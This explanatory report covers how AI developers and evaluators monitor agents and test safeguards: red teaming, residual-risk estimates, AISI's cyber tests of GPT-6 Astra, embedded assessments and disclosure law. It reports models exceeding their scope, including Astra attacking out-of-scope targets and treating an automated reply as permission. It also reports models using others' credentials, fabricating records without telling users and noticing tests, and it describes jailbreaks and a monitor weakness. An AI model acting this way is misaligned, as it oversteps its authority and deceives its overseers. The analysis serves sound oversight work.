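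OpenAI's experience shows that an absence of alerts in one area is little evidence about another. By March 2026, the system monitoring the company's internal coding agents had run for five months and analysed tens of millions of sessions without an alert at the highest severity, according to Blockchain News. If there were 20 million independent sessions and the monitor would have caught every serious incident, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents would be 0.15 per million sessions. The monitor also raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, so it was at least working.

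The break-in at Hugging Face came four months later. The coding record may have been accurate, but it covered ordinary programming, and the break-in started in tests of hacking ability. Anyone who had used the 0.15 figure to estimate the risk of those tests would have relied on evidence about a different activity.

### False alarms and privacy

A monitor that looks for rare events will usually raise more false alarms than real ones. In an invented example, a company has a million sessions a day, ten of which involve a serious incident. Its first check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it produces about 10,000 false alarms. If a person needed ten minutes to review each one, the company would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days.

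Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Staff then receive about eight real alerts and 100 false ones a day, which two or three people can handle, but the company misses one more real incident a day. OpenAI's layers work the same way. Its probes are meant to catch as many cases as possible, and the later layers use more computing to sort them.

Even in this example, about 12 of every 13 alerts that reach a person are false, and people who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully. A useful protection against this is OpenAI's rule that staff should pause the work unless they can show the alert is false. But under that rule, an unresolved false alarm can stop a large training run.

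Privacy limits who can look at an alert. OpenAI's staff can investigate the company's own research jobs, but a customer's session may contain patient records or trade secrets. When OpenAI monitors outside use of its most capable models for misaligned behaviour, it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its human reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

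This arrangement makes sense when the model is suspected of misbehaving, because the customer knows what they asked for and has good reason to stop an agent that goes beyond it. However, a small hospital may have no security team, or nobody awake when the alert arrives, so it depends more on the automatic pause.

The same arrangement would fail against misuse, because the alert would go to the person under suspicion. To catch a malicious customer, the developer's staff need to be able to look at the account, and to recognise a pattern over several weeks, the developer has to keep records for that long. It can reduce the intrusion by having software do the first checks, opening an account to staff only after a serious alert, and recording who looked at it. False alarms will still lead strangers to read some honest customers' work.

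### Evidence from real use and evidence before release

In the Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes the model's own alignment as the main protection in a large public release. It considers monitoring valuable mainly because it makes misbehaviour more visible, though monitoring also adds some protection.

That visibility matters because testers can't anticipate everything people will do with a model. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. It describes using a reasoning model to find these failures by studying how users react during a conversation. A user who rephrases a request or becomes curt may be reacting to a mistake they haven't consciously noticed.

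In July 2026, OpenAI took an internal model offline after monitoring of staff use revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. It then built new tests and safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the decision but rejects monitoring as a lasting solution. He argues that if a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions, catching each attempt only postpones the problem, because the model will get better at evading them. He thinks developers should use what they find to correct the underlying fault instead of patching one case at a time.

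His argument is persuasive for a fault that recurs. But a developer cannot correct a fault it has not seen, and the tests had missed this one. Monitoring was valuable here because it led to changes in how the model was used and to better tests for later models.

Real use is also less artificial than tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to compare two models, but not to predict how often either would misbehave after release.

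In real use, one model may look safer than another because its users gave it easier tasks. If a safeguard blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next. OpenAI's internal use reflects its researchers' work, so a model that behaves well for them may behave differently in a hospital.

Rare failures take a long time to appear. Suppose a model causes a serious incident once in a million sessions, and a limited preview has 10,000 sessions a day. A two-week preview would have a 13% chance of including at least one incident. The developer would need 300 days for a 95% chance. A wider release would produce the evidence sooner, but it would also expose more people to the risk.

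Finding harm only after it happens may be acceptable if people can undo it. If an agent occasionally books the wrong appointment, the developer can find the mistake in real use, correct it and apologise. But if someone steals the model's weights or releases a pathogen, the first alert may come too late for anyone to help. For harms like these, the developer needs evidence of safety from capability and safeguard tests before exposure begins, and should restrict the model if that evidence is weak.

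OpenAI uses two methods to get some of the benefits of real use without waiting for an incident. In the first, it removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. For tasks with tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. This gives the new model realistic work and makes comparisons fairer, although mistakes in the simulation can still reveal to the model that the task is artificial.

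In the second, OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. They change a task, watch the response and try again. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, or invented replacements for lost records without telling the user. Because the auditors search for failures deliberately, they can find in days failures that might take a year to appear in ordinary use. But they can't show how often those failures would happen in ordinary use, so the developer still needs monitoring.

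## Testing whether the safeguards work, and who should do it

A developer that relies on filters, identity checks and monitoring needs to know how well they hold up against someone determined to beat them. Ordinary use reveals little about this because most customers never try, so the developer has to arrange the attempts itself, in a safeguard evaluation. It also has to decide who should run the evaluation, since a company with a release date to meet has an interest in a favorable result.

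### From a requirement to a retest

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, divides the work into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the ones it plans to use, gathers evidence of how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Clymer and colleagues follow these steps in their safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They also attach numbers to the steps, which shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

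AISI recommends turning each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, a rule that users may not use the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Publishing terms of use is then no longer enough, because a developer meets the requirement only if the safeguards work.

OpenAI requires that Astra's safeguards "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on well-protected targets. The requirement specifies the outcomes to prevent, but not how skilled the attackers are or how often the safeguards may fail, so two evaluators could get the same results and disagree about whether Astra meets it.

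Clymer and colleagues define their attacker much more narrowly, as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. A filter that delays this person for months might delay a state laboratory by a day, so the developer needs a separate evaluation for each kind of attacker.

The developer then pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past its safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests written by experts. The red team should be more skilled than the attacker in the threat model, so that any error is on the side of caution. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer hires contractors with a record of beating safeguards and also offers rewards to the public. It gives the contractors a bonus for success and replaces those who do much worse than the others. None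 of the contractors own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find weaknesses.

The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model, and records how long the testers took. Time is a better measure than pass or fail because skilled people eventually get past nearly every safeguard. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on almost any request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

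That is about a 40-fold improvement, but only for the first person to find the method. If they publish it, the next person may need only minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team use anything a real attacker could find or buy, including other people's discoveries.

### Turning hours into residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. To estimate it, Clymer and colleagues add the delay from the safeguards to the time an attack would take without them. If someone needs *t* weeks with the unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and the safeguards delay them by *E* weeks, they must keep going for *t* + *E* weeks to reach the same chance.

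Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain attack. With the unprotected model, each person's chance of success is zero after 10 weeks, 2% after 20 weeks and 10% after 40. The red team's results suggest that the safeguards double the time an attack takes.

| How long people keep trying | People per year | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
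| 10 weeks | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 weeks | 30 | 2% | 0% |
| 40 weeks | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **1.6** | **0.2** |

If 0.1 attacks a year would succeed without the model's help, the model's contribution falls from 1.5 extra attacks a year to 0.1, or one every ten years. The developer multiplies this number by the harm from each attack and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept.

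The estimate depends heavily on the ten most persistent people. If there were 20 of them, the expected number of successes with safeguards would double to 0.4. No red team can measure how long criminals would keep trying, so the developer has to ask experts to guess. The calculation also assumes that early progress with the model doesn't lead people to keep trying for longer. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more helpful than having no model.

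Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, borrows the role of "risk owner" from other safety-critical industries. The risk owner either accepts the risk or puts more resources into reducing it. The role also covers risks that a safeguard creates. For example, training on human ratings can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model more likely to flatter its users.

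The estimate goes out of date as people discover new jailbreaks, so the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps its red team working after release. The developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still had a lot of work to do.

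The month starts only when the developer notices the problem. If the developer takes ten weeks to notice and another month to respond, the three months will already have passed. The approach also fails for harms that take only a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

A red team can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is by choosing the wrong attacks. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of monitors misleading. A monitor that catches every attack in one style may miss most attacks in another, so testers should describe the attacks they used when they report a detection rate.

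### Testing with and without the safeguards

A red team's results show how hard it is to get at a model's dangerous abilities, but not how dangerous those abilities are. Suppose attackers get past one model's safeguards 1% of the time and then succeed 10% of the time. With a second model, they get past the safeguards 10% of the time and then succeed 1% of the time. In both cases, one attempt in 1,000 leads to harm, so a developer that tests only the finished product can't tell the two models apart. But if someone finds a universal jailbreak or steals the weights, the first model becomes ten times as dangerous as the second.

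In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article for the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model with and without safeguards and publish both results. They illustrated the argument with four models that were already being replaced in 2025. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions relevant to weapons but mild enough not to set off the filters. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

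| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 looked equally dangerous when judged only on their knowledge. o1 knew far more chemistry than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but looked just as safe when judged only on compliance. Bowen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, and that o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's own service as long as nobody stole its weights.

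These conclusions were only illustrative, because Bowen and colleagues chose the cutoffs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrarily, and the questions tested only knowledge. The case study is still useful because it shows how easily readers could be misled by results from only one kind of test, with safeguards or without. At the time, most companies published only one kind. OpenAI had reported both for o1, but Anthropic had reported only tests without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

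Testing both ways takes more time, and a developer doesn't always need to. If a model is far below every threshold even without safeguards, the strength of its filters hardly affects the risk of severe harm. The developer in the opening example isn't in that position, because its quick tests showed that the model answers difficult virology questions. If it spends the two weeks strengthening the filters, it should set aside several days for skilled people to attack them.

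### What the Astra test left open

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra assessed the model without safeguards rather than the product. The Institute used a pre-release version and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI designed to block hacking. Without that protection, the rate of completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install, was 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

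The result is good evidence that, in this setting, Astra was able to go beyond its task and fairly prone to doing so. After AISI clarified in the instructions that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A company that sets up an approval step should therefore make sure a person answers or the system refuses by default.

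The test doesn't show how often a customer's copy of Astra would complete such an attack. In the same simulation, the rate would fall to about 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, and to 14.6% if they stopped half. AISI could measure the actual rate by repeating the runs with the classifiers on. Even then, the rate would apply to a hacking task with tempting targets, whereas most customers use the model for other work.

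AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Even the comparison between models would be misleading if one recognised the simulation more often than another.

The same question arose in December, when AISI published its results from Zero Energy, the simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra can clearly solve the simulation, though 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

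AISI had again disabled the safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

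OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product has stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about what AISI measured, but OpenAI would need a safeguard evaluation to support the claim that the safeguards work. AISI's result makes that evaluation more important, because the safeguards now have to restrain a much more capable model.

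### Why a developer can't just multiply the layers

Most products have several safeguards, and a developer who tests each one separately and multiplies the results can misjudge how much misuse gets past all of them. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model and that, tested alone, the model's refusals let through 20% of attempts, the filters 10%, and account monitoring 50%. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%, so the developer expects ten attempts to succeed.

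The multiplication is correct only if getting past one layer makes someone no more likely to get past the next. If 20 of the 1,000 attempts come from experts, who pass each layer nine times in ten, and the overall rate for each layer stays the same, the separate tests would give the same results as before.

| | 20 expert attempts | 980 other attempts | All 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the model's refusals | 90% | 18.6% | 20% |
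| Pass the filters | 90% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Pass account monitoring | 90% | 49.2% | 50% |
| **Number that pass all three** | **14.6** | **7.5** | **22.1** |

About 22 attempts now succeed, more than twice as many as the developer expected. The experts make 2% of the attempts but account for about two-thirds of the successes. Testing each layer separately can't reveal this, because the same results are consistent with anything from no successes, if each layer catches exactly what the others miss, to 100, if everyone who gets past the filters also gets past the other two layers.

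This affects what the developer should improve. Halving the share of ordinary attempts that pass the filters would reduce the total only from 22 to about 18, while halving the share of expert attempts that pass would reduce it to about 15.

The developer's red team should include skilled people who attack all the layers of safeguards together, and the developer should report their results separately from everyone else's. If 100 ordinary testers each made one attempt on the whole system, there would be a 46% chance that none of them succeeded, and the developer might conclude that its safeguards were excellent. If 20 experts did the same, about 15 would succeed.

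Testing all the safeguards together isn't always practical. If the developer banned its testers whenever monitoring caught them, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling the testers when they would have been banned and adding the time it would take to get a new account, as measured by a second team. This is a sensible compromise, but it could overstate the delay if people who are good at beating filters are also good at getting back in after a ban.

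### How much access outsiders need

A developer knows its own safeguards best, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. AISI therefore recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or check the developer's evidence. How much they can learn depends on the access the developer gives them.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three access levels.

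| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | The basics, such as which safeguards are in place | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see some of its internal activity | More detail, such as how well the filters perform | A large increase in capability |
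| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal workings, and test the filters separately | Nearly everything relevant, including full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Even at AL1, the developer can provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or let evaluators turn the filters off. AL3 gives evaluators the best chance of finding abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

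Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels mainly for capability tests. Deeper access doesn't make a safeguard evaluation more realistic, because a real attacker sees only the finished product. But inside knowledge can help evaluators find a weakness that attackers might take months to discover. It is probably best to use two teams, one that knows only what the public knows and another that knows how the safeguards work.

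Too little time can limit outside evaluators as much as too little access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

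A developer two weeks from release can't give evaluators 20 business days without delaying the release. A reasonable compromise is to give them an unfinished version early and leave a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

Giving evaluators more access also brings risks. They might leak trade secrets or details of how the filters work, and a dishonest evaluator could use the unprotected model for an attack. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and recording what they do.

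### Evaluators inside the company

Some safeguards are hard to test from outside at any access level, because they depend on how the company works. Charnock also led a second paper, which recommends putting independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want these embedded assessments to cover at least three areas:

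- monitoring: whether it covers the important things that internal agents do, and whether staff follow up on its alerts
- permissions: what restrictions the company puts on its agents, and whether the agents can get around them
- alignment: whether models show worrying behaviour, such as deception, at any stage from training to use

METR ran the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. METR thought this weakness would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

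For the second assessment, after the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Being on site helped them ask questions and get more complete records. But they couldn't query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, so even outsiders working on site may see only what the company decides to give them. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

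Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every three months. They want evaluators to have the final say over the text, with the company allowed to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. If a removal affected the conclusions, the evaluators would say so. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body.

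These terms matter for independence, because an evaluator that works at a company's invitation may want to be invited back. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so an evaluator may also have to check its own earlier advice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should have to wait before taking a job with one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. A similar wait before joining the developer itself would do more for independence. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

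Charnock and colleagues mention the option of an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would undermine the evaluators' independence. If developers used the clause whenever the findings were bad, the public would see only good reports. At the very least, the evaluators should be free to announce that an assessment took place and that the developer ended it.

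Secrecy is also a legitimate concern. Evaluators working in a company's office may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and a detailed account of a weak monitor could help an attacker. The company can keep evaluators away from unrelated work, and evaluators can wait to publish details of a weakness until the company has fixed it. Courts may also force evaluators to hand over their findings, which is a harder problem. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a security breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that allows one takes a legal risk that its less careful rivals avoid.

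The amount of work depends mostly on how long evaluators stay. The pilot at Anthropic took about 15 working days. Four evaluators working all year would put in about 900, or 60 times as many, and the company would also have to vet and supervise them. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be greater for evaluation organisations than for developers, because evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from testing models before release.

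Thorough safeguard testing is probably worth the cost for companies that give powerful agents wide access to their own systems, since the Hugging Face incident alone caused OpenAI expensive delays. A small company whose models are far behind the frontier would gain much less, and may only need an outside team to attack its filters for a few weeks. If evaluators are scarce, they should start with the safeguard whose failure would cause the most harm.

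### What California makes developers disclose

Companies can refuse voluntary assessments, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some disclosure compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

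*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check what the companies claim. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to become better able to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

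Disclosure alone doesn't show that a safeguard works, because a company can accurately describe its filters without anyone having tried to get past them. An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers to hire an outside organisation each year to audit whether they have complied with it. This is a stronger check, but its value depends on how much the company has committed to do.

AI companies' safety commitments were weak in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many companies could have improved a lot without inventing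 anything new.

Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and most had almost no commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

The scores measure what companies have promised in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for including a commitment without assessing its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring required subjective judgement. They based the criteria on earlier work co-written by one of the team, and another group might have weighted them differently. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the ranking is out of date.

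The vague wording matters more now that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to fine than one that promises a specific result, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each level of risk with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For example, a company could promise that once a model reaches "High" in biology, it will release the model only if a skilled red team needs at least 200 hours to get useful help from it. The number would be open to debate, but an auditor could check whether the company had met it.
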